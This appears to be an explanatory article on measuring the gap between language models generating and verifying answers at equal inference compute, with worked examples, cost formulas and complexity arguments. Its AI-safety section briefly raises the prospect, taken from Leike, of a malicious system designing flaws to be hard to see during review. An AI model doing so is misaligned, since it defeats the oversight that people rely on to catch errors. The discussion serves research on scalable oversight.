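# Equal inference compute in comparisons of generation and verification by language models

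## The claim that checking is easier, and the problem of unequal compute

A language model acts as a generator (or solver) when it produces an answer to a problem, and as a verifier (or judge) when it receives the problem with a proposed answer and decides whether that answer is correct. One model can fill both roles. Researchers have often found that models are better at verifying than generating, and they call the difference the generation-verification gap. The size of the gap, and whether it exists at all, depends partly on how much inference compute each role gets. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Researchers usually measure it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or in floating-point operations.

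A grade-school problem shows the two roles. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems, and printed three of them with solutions. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left? A generator has to get from this text to a number. A verifier might also receive the printed solution, in which Tina has 36 sodas, three people drink 9, two people drink 8, and the total with the last person's 5 is 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25, leaving 11. The arithmetic is right, but the final 3 doesn't correspond to anything anyone drank. The party drank 22 sodas and left 14. (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain breaking errors, and this seems to be one.) A verifier that checks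 only the arithmetic will accept the solution. To find out where the 3 comes from, it has to count the drinks again, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

On many other tasks, checking takes less work than generating. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver must try many candidates against the constraints but anyone can check a finished grid. Cobbe and colleagues, writing about word problems, called verification a simpler task than generation "in general". More recently, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, build a training method on what they describe as a fundamental asymmetry between the two. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, begin by observing that a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately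 than "What is the capital of France?" They also point out that the same term is used for different comparisons: recognizing a fact against recalling it, checking a computation against carrying it out, and preferring good prose against writing it. Unequal compute causes the most trouble when the task is a computation, because extra reasoning can change both the answer and the verdict.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, made the general claim in 2022. "Evaluation is easier than generation", he wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calling this "a very general property that holds across many domains", among them sport, consumer products and hiring. His best-quantified example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes its authors roughly 1,000 hours or more, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate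 committees agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. That is about 15 percentage points above chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62 percent of the time. The example still shows that "easier" in the claim means reaching a useful verdict with less effort, in this case about a hundredth of the authors' effort.

Leike himself lists exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine. Wei adds that the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to compute, and that some essays take longer to fact-check than to write. In the extreme case, from computability theory, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects more broadly. In *My AI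 Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the belief that verifying solutions is generally easy, and he traces much of their disagreement about AI to his own rejection of that belief. He argues that if verification were easy, people could safely delegate work in some deep and general sense. Wentworth is disputing that checking is easy, while Leike claims only that it is easier than generation. For example, a buyer can miss a hidden fault in a refrigerator even though judging refrigerators is far easier than building them.

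For AI safety, the question is whether people, or models they trust, can oversee systems whose work they could not have produced. Leike argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a code base written entirely by a language model. A second model can point out suspected bugs, though, and a person can judge whether a suspected bug is real more easily than find it unaided. This works only while checking stays easier than doing, and Leike concedes in his 2022 post that it may not, because a malicious system could design flaws to be hard to see, and code too dangerous to run might be easier to rewrite than to review. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that aligning models whose actions people no longer understand remains unsolved.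 The gaps measured between generation and verification in current models are among the few pieces of evidence on whether checking will stay easier, so it is important to know whether a gap comes from the task or from a generous compute allowance for the judge.

### How models spend compute on answers and verdicts

A model can answer the question about Tina's sodas with just a number, or it can first write out the steps, called a chain of thought. Writing the steps takes more compute, since the model does a round of calculation for every token, but the improvement in accuracy is often worth it. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to write full solutions, it solved 20.6 percent of the problems, compared with 5.2 percent when they trained it to output only the final answer.

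In self-consistency, or majority voting, the model writes many chains of thought for the same problem, and the most common final answer is chosen. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains per problem. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5 percent with a single chain to 74.4 percent. They attribute the gain to correct chains tending to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. The method has no verifier, so the whole gain comes from using about 40 times as much compute for generation.

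In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues ranked 100 solutions per problem in this way and gained about as much as they would have from a model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with more candidates up to about 400, then fell. They suggest this is probably because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Their baseline was a single solution, so the gain reflects the combined effect of 100 attempts and a verifier, and cannot show whether judging one solution is easier than writing one.

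The verifier in that experiment was discriminative, meaning it scored a solution without writing any reasoning. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) prompts the model with "Let's verify step by step", samples several rationales for the same solution and averages their scores, which reduces the effect of an error in any one rationale. This applies self-consistency to verification. An experimenter can let the solver, the verifier or both use written reasoning, repeated samples, or tools such as a calculator.

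### What unequal compute does to the measured gap

Suppose an experimenter tests one model on open-ended mathematics problems, once with direct answers and once with a chain of thought, and gets the results in this table. The numbers are invented.

| | Solves the problem | Judges a solution (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40% | 60% |
| With reasoning | 70% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects (one minus the false positive rate). Plain accuracy misleads when one kind of solution is much more common, since a judge that accepts everything scores 90 percent on a set in which 90 percent of the solutions are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that screened 1,000 responses for safety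 violations, 83 of which were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90 percent to 85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81 percent to 75).

Even balanced accuracy does not belong on the same scale as a solving rate. A judge who tosses a coin gets 50 percent, while a solver who guesses at a number of sodas gets close to nothing. To correct for this, imagine a judge who knows the right verdict for a share *k* of the solutions, correct and incorrect alike, and tosses a coin over the rest. This judge is right about all the known ones and half of the others:

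balanced accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2

Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected verification score:

*k* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A balanced accuracy of 60 percent thus becomes a score of 20, and 80 percent becomes 60. The coin does not have to be fair, because if the judge accepts a share *g* of the solutions it is unsure about, the true positive rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, the false positive rate is (1 − *k*)*g*, and their difference is *k* for any *g*. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and Collot and colleagues recommend it, or equivalently balanced accuracy, for choosing judges. Davidson and colleagues instead correct for luck by subtracting the score that a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict, which leaves *k*/2 for an even mix of right and wrong candidates. Two papers can therefore report different gaps for the same judge.

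Real judges don't sort solutions so neatly into known and unknown, and their scores also depend on which wrong answers they see. Davidson and colleagues note that "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". On a multiple-choice test the solver can guess too, so the solving rate needs its own correction.

On open-ended problems, an experimenter who lets the model reason when judging but not when solving gets a gap of 60 − 40 = +20, and concludes that the model verifies better than it generates. The gap is 60 − 70 = −10 with reasoning in both roles and 20 − 40 = −20 with reasoning in neither, so the positive result came entirely from the reasoning that only the judge had. Omitting the chance correction would also turn the gap positive, because the comparison with reasoning in both roles would then give 80 − 70 = +10.

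Real models could behave differently. If the judge had reached 90 percent balanced accuracy with reasoning, its corrected score would be 80, and a gap of +10 would remain under equal treatment. There are also good reasons to give the judge more compute than the solver, such as testing whether a slow, careful reviewer can reliably check a fast writer that uses little compute. A positive result would support that arrangement, but it would only weakly support Leike's principle, because the NeurIPS reviewers in Leike's example spent a hundredth of the effort of the people they were judging.

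### Two meanings of equal compute

A per-call comparison sets one solving attempt beside one judging attempt and allows each the same reasoning, samples and tools. The −10 above is a per-call result, and it compares what the model can do in each role. Even with equal allowances, a model may use less compute when it judges because it may write less. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that, on 181 mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per problem when it solved them and 193 when it verified solutions from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Both arrangements reached the same accuracy.

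A fixed-budget comparison sets the total compute and compares ways to use it, such as generating many solutions and taking a vote, or generating fewer and checking each one. The total must include both the solutions and the verdicts. The 193 tokens seem to be GPT-4o's alone. That is the right figure for somebody who hosts the small model and pays for the large one, but a full budget would add the tokens that Qwen3-4B used to generate up to 64 solutions per problem. Counting all the compute can reverse a conclusion. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given 32 written verdicts per solution, matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. When they also counted the verdicts, the same method needed eight times as much compute as self-consistency to match it.

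A per-call result does not establish which way of using a fixed amount of compute is better. For example, suppose the invented model solves every problem with a probability of 70 percent on each independent attempt, accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and rejects 80 percent of incorrect ones, and uses as much compute for a verdict as for a solution. Four calls can then produce either four solutions and a vote, or two solutions with one verdict each, with any tie broken at random. With two solutions, both are right 49 percent of the time. Exactly one is right 42 percent of the time, and the procedure picks it in 80 percent of those cases. The procedure with verdicts therefore gives a correct solution about 83 percent of the time.

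The vote's accuracy depends on whether wrong attempts agree with each other, which neither per-call score measures. If every wrong attempt ends in a different number, the vote gives the right answer about 94 percent of the time. If all of them contain the same mistake, as they might if every solver added the same stray 3 to Tina's total, this falls to 78 percent. Checking is therefore 11 points less accurate than voting in the first case and about 4 points more accurate in the second. The solver and judge are the same in both cases, and the judge scores 10 points lower per call than the solver.

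We also cannot infer how well a model generates or checks solutions from which method wins at equal compute. When voting beats checking, the judge may be poor, but it may also be a good judge whose long verdicts use a lot of compute, or one that mostly confirms the answers voting had already found. Checking can win with a mediocre judge if each verdict takes little enough compute. And because a judge can only choose among the solutions it receives, even a perfect judge cannot help on a problem where every attempt failed.

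A system can also use its compute budget on a single longer attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies a system that has a first answer and must either accept it or use more compute on one more step, such as a check. Its conditions for a fair comparison include counting the verifier calls and testing a solver that had a larger compute budget from the start, which was the most important baseline in its experiments. They also include counting the correct first answers that a method changes, because average accuracy can rise even when the method makes some correct answers wrong.

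## How to count and match inference compute

Experimenters have matched generation and verification on calls, tokens, arithmetic operations, tool use, time and money. Two methods can be equal in one of these units and far apart in another. For example, a comparison that counts the verifier's calls can still be unfair if one call uses far more compute than another.

### Units of inference compute

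The number of calls is the easiest quantity to equalize, because an experimenter can fix it before running anything, but it doesn't reflect the length of each call. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Six copies debating for three rounds make 18 calls, about as many as a self-consistency vote over 20 samples. But each copy reads the conversation from earlier rounds, so the number of tokens per round rises steeply. Verification also adds input tokens, because a judge has to read a solution before ruling on it.

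Token counts measure output length but not model size. A token from a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 21 times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 1.5 billion. Counting floating-point operations corrects for this difference.

Tools add compute that the model's own token count leaves out. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures the compute of models that search the web in tool calls. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On GAIA, an easier benchmark for such systems, another model, K2, made 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check one. These counts exclude the reasoning between calls and the work of an auxiliary model that organizes the pages inside the search tool and decides whether to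 browse further.

A model may also leave much of its allowance unused. When Zeng and colleagues raised the allowance of one Qwen model from 15 calls to 50, it made only slightly more calls. They could get more calls by telling a model to keep searching after it had answered, which raised accuracy at first but lowered it when they extended the search too far. Making the generator and verifier use their whole allowance may therefore change their accuracy as well as the compute they use.

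Time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a single graphics processor. One solution to a competition problem took 273 seconds, four took 288, and thirty-two took 1,434, so the first three extra solutions added only 15 seconds. Models also read faster than they write. According to *DiFR* (2025), a model performs the same operations on a token in both cases, but it often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second when reading because it can process them together. This is why a discriminative verifier in Montgomery and colleagues' tests added 2.0 percent to the operations but only 0.1 percent to the time.

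Monetary cost combines several of these quantities. A provider typically charges one price per input token and another per output token, and either price can change while the computation stays the same.

### The standard cost formula

A language model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying its parameters by numbers computed from the text and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, so a model with *P* parameters performs about 2*P* operations per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, *P* is the number used per token.

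Singhi and colleagues apply this to output tokens. Suppose that one model fills both roles, that a solution has *T* tokens and that a verdict, including its reasoning, has λ*T* tokens. The model writes *S* solutions and judges each one *V* times, which makes *SV* verdicts:

operations for solutions = 2*PT* × *S*

operations for verdicts = 2*P*λ*T* × *SV*

total = 2*PT* × *S*(1 + λ*V*)

Since 2*PT* is the cost of one solution, the total cost in solution-equivalents is:

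*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

For a vote, *V* is zero and the compute is *S*. If another method uses 16 solutions with 32 verdicts each, and a verdict is twice as long as a solution, each solution and its verdicts take 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, for a total of 1,040. A vote over the same 16 solutions takes 16 units, so a comparison at 16 solutions gives the method with verdicts 65 times as much compute. To match it, the vote would need 1,040 solutions.

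If the verifier and solver differ in size, λ has to be multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's parameter count to the solver's. With a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter solver, the compute in the example falls from the equivalent of 1,040 of the solver's solutions to 64. If the sizes are swapped, it rises to nearly 22,000 of the small model's solutions.

### What the formula leaves out

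The formula omits the text that the verifier reads. Reading a token also takes about 2*P* operations, so a verdict on a solution of *T* tokens uses compute for at least *T* more tokens than the formula counts. If the model rereads the solution for each of the 32 verdicts, the total in the example rises from 1,040 to 1,552. If it reads each solution once and reuses the result, the total is 1,056. The omission matters more when verdicts are short, as with a discriminative verifier, which would seem to use almost no compute even though it reads every solution.

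Systems that work through many steps can process far more input tokens than they generate as output. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds verifiers for tasks done by AI agents. On 58 tasks, the system used 97.0 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens, so counting only output tokens would miss 97 percent of the total.

Whether input tokens are counted can change the size of a measured difference. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested a Qwen model on 11 problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model either started each attempt afresh or saw its earlier failed proofs with their error messages, which is called repair. A repair attempt had about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh one. With 200,000 total tokens for each method, repair solved 25.9 percentage points fewer problems than starting afresh (95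 percent interval from −50.4 to −2.4), although a second statistical test did not confirm the difference. With 20,000 generated tokens for each method, the difference was −0.4 points (−19.2 to +17.7). The two budgets also differ in size, so the choice of which tokens to count may not explain the whole change.

Another omission is the actual length of solutions and verdicts. Singhi and colleagues took λ = 2 from the caps they set, 2,048 tokens for a verdict and 1,024 for a solution. The examples they used to train the verifier tended to be longer than the solutions, which was a reason to allow longer verdicts, but a cap doesn't show how much a model writes. If GPT-4o's average token counts for verifying and solving in *Variation in Verification* are the lengths of single calls, λ is 0.4. Montgomery and colleagues measured 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations for 32 solutions and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ for one written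 verdict on each by a verifier of the same size, a ratio of about 1.5. The 16 solutions with 32 verdicts each would take 221 units of compute at a ratio of 0.4, 784 at 1.5 and 1,040 at 2. A measured average can also mislead if it comes from the wrong calls. *LatentSift* (2026), a study of verifiers for software engineering, reports an average of 22.9 thousand tokens per verifier call across all candidate solutions, but 18.9 thousand across those that survived earlier filters. Using the overall average would overstate the compute for checking the survivors by about a fifth.

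The formula also leaves out the compute used for training. To train their verifier, Singhi and colleagues drew four solutions to each of 7,500 problems and had GPT-4o write four verdicts on each solution, up to 120,000 in all. They then kept a balanced set of verdicts that agreed with the answer key. This one-time compute becomes small per problem if people use the verifier often enough. The help from GPT-4o is harder to account for. The verifier learned from explanations by a stronger model that had the reference solution in its prompt, and no number of inference tokens gives the solver equivalent help. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less inference compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. A comparison meant to isolate the difficulty of the two tasks would have to train the solver with similar help, or train neither model.

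Reusing text can make verification take less compute than a full token count suggests. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for text a model has processed, so the model can skip most of that computation when another prompt starts with the same text. About 93 to 94 percent of the input tokens in *Veritas* came from such a cache. Its total is 2.5 million tokens if we count only output, between 8 and 10 million if we add new input, and 99.5 million if we add all input. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses a generous convention that counts unique tokens and prices its runs as if caching were perfect and cache reads were free.

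A verifier can't always use the solver's cache. *TokenPB* (2026), a robotics study, notes that a separate verifier has to process the input with its own parameters before it can reuse anything. Two verifiers that share most of their layers can share some of the computation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers two verifiers built from one 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, which differ only in the last four layers. Together they count as 7 × (24 + 4 + 4)/28 = 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, provided both receive the same tokens and use the same stored results.

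The estimate of 2*P* operations per token leaves out attention, through which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes little compute in short texts, but the amount grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with 405 billion parameters reading a million tokens, *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for the parameters and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for attention, five times as many. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also counts the resources used to fetch stored results from memory, and estimates that attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the parameters once a model writes more than 4,096 tokens.

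This affects generation and verification unequally. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' model, the attention computation for writing *L* tokens after an input of *I* tokens is proportional to (2*I* + *L*)*L*. For a very short problem, writing a solution of *T* tokens takes computation proportional to *T*², while writing a verdict of the same length takes 3*T*², because the verifier's input includes the solution. The standard formula gives the same figure for both. With long chains of thought, the verdict could take nearly three times as much compute, although several verdicts on one solution can share some of the memory traffic.

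### Proof-step verification matched on output tokens and on all tokens

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, matched a verifier with voting once on output tokens and once on all tokens. Their verifier is a chain of model calls. Qwen3-14B first answers a question, and gpt-oss-20b rewrites the answer as a series of small steps, each supported by a citation, a computation or a statement in the problem. Further calls to Qwen3-14B judge the steps, overrule pedantic objections and sometimes accept a step by recording an extra assumption. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies an answer or declines to give one.

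The system made three attempts at each of 100 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It certified an answer in 105 of the 300 attempts, a coverage of 35 percent, and 92 of those answers matched the key. Its precision, the share of given answers that are correct, was 87.6 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the solver's first answers to all the questions. Most of this gain came from declining to answer, so it doesn't mean that the system solved more problems.

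A vote can also decline. Gupta and colleagues drew up to 30 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and accepted the most common one only if enough draws agreed. To decide how many draws would be fair, they compared average token use per question:

| | Output tokens | Input tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 44,761 | 71,628 | 116,389 |
| One solver draw | 5,284 | 795 | 6,079 |
| Draws that match the verifier | 8.47 | – | 19.15 |

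They rounded these down to 8 and 19 draws. Input makes up 62 percent of the verifier's tokens but only 13 percent of the tokens in a solver draw, so counting input tokens more than doubles the number of draws allowed for voting.

The results also depend on how draws with no readable answer are treated. A strict rule counts them as disagreement, while a lenient rule ignores them. The next table gives the most selective result under each rule. The verifier's interval comes from resampling the questions. The voting intervals use the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, which Gupta and colleagues applied to the strict vote with 8 draws.

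| | Coverage | Correct / answered | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, three runs | 35% | 92/105 | 87.6% (78–96) |
| 8 draws, strict | 35% | 29/35 | 82.9% (67–92) |
| 8 draws, lenient | 57% | 47/57 | 82.5% (71–90) |
| 19 draws, strict | 28% | 23/28 | 82.1% (64–92) |
| 19 draws, lenient | 47% | 40/47 | 85.1% (72–93) |

With 8 draws, the strict rule accepts an answer only if all eight agree, which happens to give the same coverage as the verifier. The verifier's precision is 4.8 points higher (95 percent interval −8.2 to +18.5), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate advantage for voting to a large one for the verifier.

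With 19 draws, no agreement threshold gives 35 percent coverage, so voting and the verifier can't be compared as directly. Under the lenient rule, voting gives 40 correct and 7 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the verifier averages about 31 correct and 4 wrong. Which is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The intervals overlap too much to tell from 100 questions whether changing the unit alters the ranking.

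How unreadable draws were treated had a larger visible effect than how many draws were used. With all 30 draws, the strict rule gave 29 correct answers out of 35, the same as with 8 draws, while the most selective lenient result was 38 out of 41, or 92.7 percent. Two of those 41 answers depended on only three or four readable draws. Thirty draws use 1.57 times as many total tokens as the verifier but about 3.5 times as many output tokens, so how far this result exceeds the verifier's budget also depends on which tokens are counted.

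Neither 8 nor 19 draws is the correct match for every purpose. If reading a token takes a fifth to a third as much processing time as writing one, in line with the speeds in *DiFR*, the verifier's compute would be enough for about 11 or 12 draws. Caching could lower that number, and any conversion from tokens to operations is uncertain because the two models are different. Gupta and colleagues treat tokens only as a proxy for operations, time or money.

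The experiment also measures more than a model's ability to judge. The system failed to finish 112 of the 300 attempts, usually because a loop of calls stalled. In a separate run with different settings, 52 of the 88 questions it finished never reached a judge, because the rewriting step had not produced a usable proof. A poor result for the verifier could therefore come from poor rewriting. Gupta and colleagues also did not test a single judging call with the same token budget. Unlike a vote, the verifier provides a proof that a person can inspect. But when other language models examined the 105 certified proofs without the answer key, they accepted only 61 to 68 percent, depending on how their verdicts were combined.

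## What theory predicts under equal compute

If the judge leads only because it gets more compute, equal compute should remove that lead at any budget. If judging really takes less compute than solving, the gap should appear at some budgets and not others. Suppose that judging takes 1,000 steps and solving takes a million. With 500 steps each, both fail. With 10,000 steps each, the judge succeeds and the solver fails, and with two million each, both succeed. The gap should therefore appear at budgets between the compute needed for judging and the compute needed for solving. An experiment that matches compute at only one budget can miss a real gap if that budget falls outside this range.

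### The argument from NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require as they grow, gives the clearest example of easy checking. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. A computer can check a proposed route through 20 vertices by confirming that each vertex appears once and looking up 20 edges. If it searches for a route by trying every order, it may have to go through 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possibilities. Storing results for subsets of the vertices reduces the search to on the order of *n*²2ⁿ steps for *n* vertices. This is about 400 million steps for 20 vertices and 10³⁴ for 100, while the check grows only from 20 edges to 100.

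Finding a Hamiltonian cycle belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time method finds Hamiltonian cycles in all graphs that have them. If an experimenter then allowed both roles *n*³ steps, or any other polynomial number, the judge would always finish on large enough graphs, but the solver would sometimes fail. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models and the models that score their responses.

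The argument concerns the hardest graphs and what happens as they grow, so it implies nothing about a particular test set. The gap on 20-vertex graphs closes when the generator and the verifier each get 400 million steps. Some large graphs are also easy, because a Hamiltonian cycle always exists and a computer can find one quickly if every vertex has edges to at least half of the graph's vertices. The argument also assumes that the verifier checks correctly, but a language model may misread an edge.

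### When the judge has to solve the problem again

A Hamiltonian cycle is its own certificate, since the route contains everything needed to check it. But no known type of short proof covers every graph without a Hamiltonian cycle, so a judge who is told only that a graph has none may have to search as long as the solver did. A judge can also easily measure the length of a proposed tour but may have to search to confirm that no shorter one exists. Many answers from language models, such as a bare number of sodas, also lack the information that would make them easy to check.

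Consider a judge who solves the problem independently and accepts the proposed answer only if the two answers match. Let *q* be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and *m* the probability that a wrong answer from the judge matches a wrong proposal. For a single problem:

true positive rate = *q*

false positive rate = (1 − *q*)*m*

chance-corrected verification score = *q* − (1 − *q*)*m*

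With the same model and the same compute, the solver is also right with probability *q*, so the gap is −(1 − *q*)*m*. The gap is zero if wrong answers never coincide and negative if they sometimes do. With *q* at 70 percent and *m* at 50 percent, the judge scores 15 points below the solver.

Combining problems of different difficulty can produce a gap between verification and solving even when the judge only solves the problems again. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the other half, and its wrong answers are different every time. If it judges its own answers by solving each problem again, it accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Its verification score is 100 and its solving rate is 50 percent, a gap of +50 at nearly equal compute. An experimenter can avoid this by giving the judge one right and one wrong answer to every problem.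 The judge then rejects the right answers to the hard problems, so its score falls to 50 and the gap is zero.

A chain of thought gives the judge more information than a bare answer. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) assume that a verifier can check each step using the problem and the earlier steps. They point out that a solution can pass all these checks without making progress toward an answer. Similarly, a partial route through a graph can follow only real edges and still reach a dead end.

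### How sampling turns a verifier into a generator

A generator that rarely succeeds can keep drawing solutions until a verifier accepts one, a procedure called rejection sampling. Suppose each draw is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The expected number of draws, *E*, satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, because the first draw always takes place and with probability 1 − *p* the process starts again. Therefore:

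*E* = 1/*p*

At *p* = 0.01 this is 100 draws on average, but the chance that 100 draws contain a correct solution is only 63 percent, and about 300 draws are needed for a 95 percent chance. For a graph of 20 vertices with a single Hamiltonian cycle, a random order of the vertices is correct with probability about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so 1/*p* is the same 6 × 10¹⁶ as before.

An imperfect verifier accepts a draw either because it is correct and the verifier recognizes it, with probability *p* × TPR, or because it is wrong and the verifier misses the error, with probability (1 − *p*) × FPR. (TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.) The share of accepted solutions that are correct is:

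*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

With *p* = 0.01, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent. The verifier seems excellent, with a balanced accuracy of 92.5 percent and a chance-corrected score of 85, compared with a solving rate of 1 percent. But for every correct solution there are 99 wrong ones, so even a small false positive rate lets through more wrong solutions than right ones. The same verifier does much better with a stronger generator:

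| Chance that a draw is correct | Average draws, perfect verifier | Average draws, imperfect verifier | Accepted solutions that are correct, imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17.1 | 15% |
| 10% | 10 | 7.4 | 67% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 92% |

In the first row, the imperfect verifier uses fewer draws because it usually stops at a wrong solution. It raises the share of correct solutions from 1 percent to 15, an increase that empirical studies call verifier gain. To raise that share to 90 percent, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Repeated verdicts could achieve this if their errors were independent. Requiring two acceptances would raise the share from 15 percent to 77, and requiring three would raise it to 98, though the verifier would then accept only 73 percent of the correct solutions. If the verifier makes the same mistake every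 time, further verdicts use compute without increasing the share.

The derivation also gives the budget a solver needs to match a judge. If a verdict uses λ times as much compute as a solution, rejection sampling with a perfect verifier uses (1 + λ)/*p* solution-equivalents on average. With λ = 1, that is 5 when *p* is 40 percent and 200 when *p* is 1 percent. A model that can recognize a correct answer can therefore find one with a moderately larger budget if it already produces correct answers fairly often. If it almost never does, a gap will remain at any practical equal budget unless the model has a better method than sampling whole solutions.

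Checking each step can sometimes reduce the number of steps a generator must produce. Suppose a solution has ten steps and each is correct with a probability of 63 percent, so about 1 percent of complete solutions are correct. Finding a correct one by drawing complete solutions takes 100 draws on average, or 1,000 steps. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator redraws only the wrong ones, the generator produces about 16 steps on average. Balcan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for verifiers that learn from an expert's corrections, assuming that at least one generator has some small chance of producing a correct next step. In their analysis, wrong final solutions come mainly from the verifier's false acceptances, while a false rejection often only requires another try. The ten-step figures would not hold for a search with dead ends.

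### Learning to verify without learning to generate

Easy checking is of little use if a model can learn to check only by learning to solve. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examine a kind of verifier for which this seems likely. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that scores a response. An implicit reward model has no such layer, and its score measures how much more probable training has made the response:

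*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the response, π the trained model, π_ref the model before training, and β a positive constant. A higher score means a higher probability of writing the response, so it seems a good verifier of this kind would have to become a good generator.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score correct responses above incorrect ones and still rarely produce a correct one. For any margin δ, there is a model that scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, but whose chance of producing a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times that of the original model. They build it by multiplying the original probability of each correct response by that factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling shifts every score for a problem by the same amount, which preserves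 the margin. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. If the original model answered correctly once in a million attempts, the new model would do so fewer than three times in a million, although it would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

They call a generator efficient if 1/*p*, where *p* is its probability of a correct response, grows at most polynomially with problem length. If the original model is not efficient, the verifier built from it may not be either. The construction starts from the set of correct responses. The theorem establishes only that such a verifier exists, not whether training would find it or how much computation it would need. The bound also becomes useless when the margin δ is large compared with β. With δ = 1 and β = 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³.

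Razin and colleagues also tested what a small model learns in training. They trained Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, on graphs that each contained a Hamiltonian cycle. For each graph, the training data included one order of the vertices that formed such a cycle and one that did not. On new graphs, the implicit reward model ranked the correct order higher 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit reward model and 50 percent for guessing. But the implicit reward model generated no correct cycle for any graph in the training or test sets.

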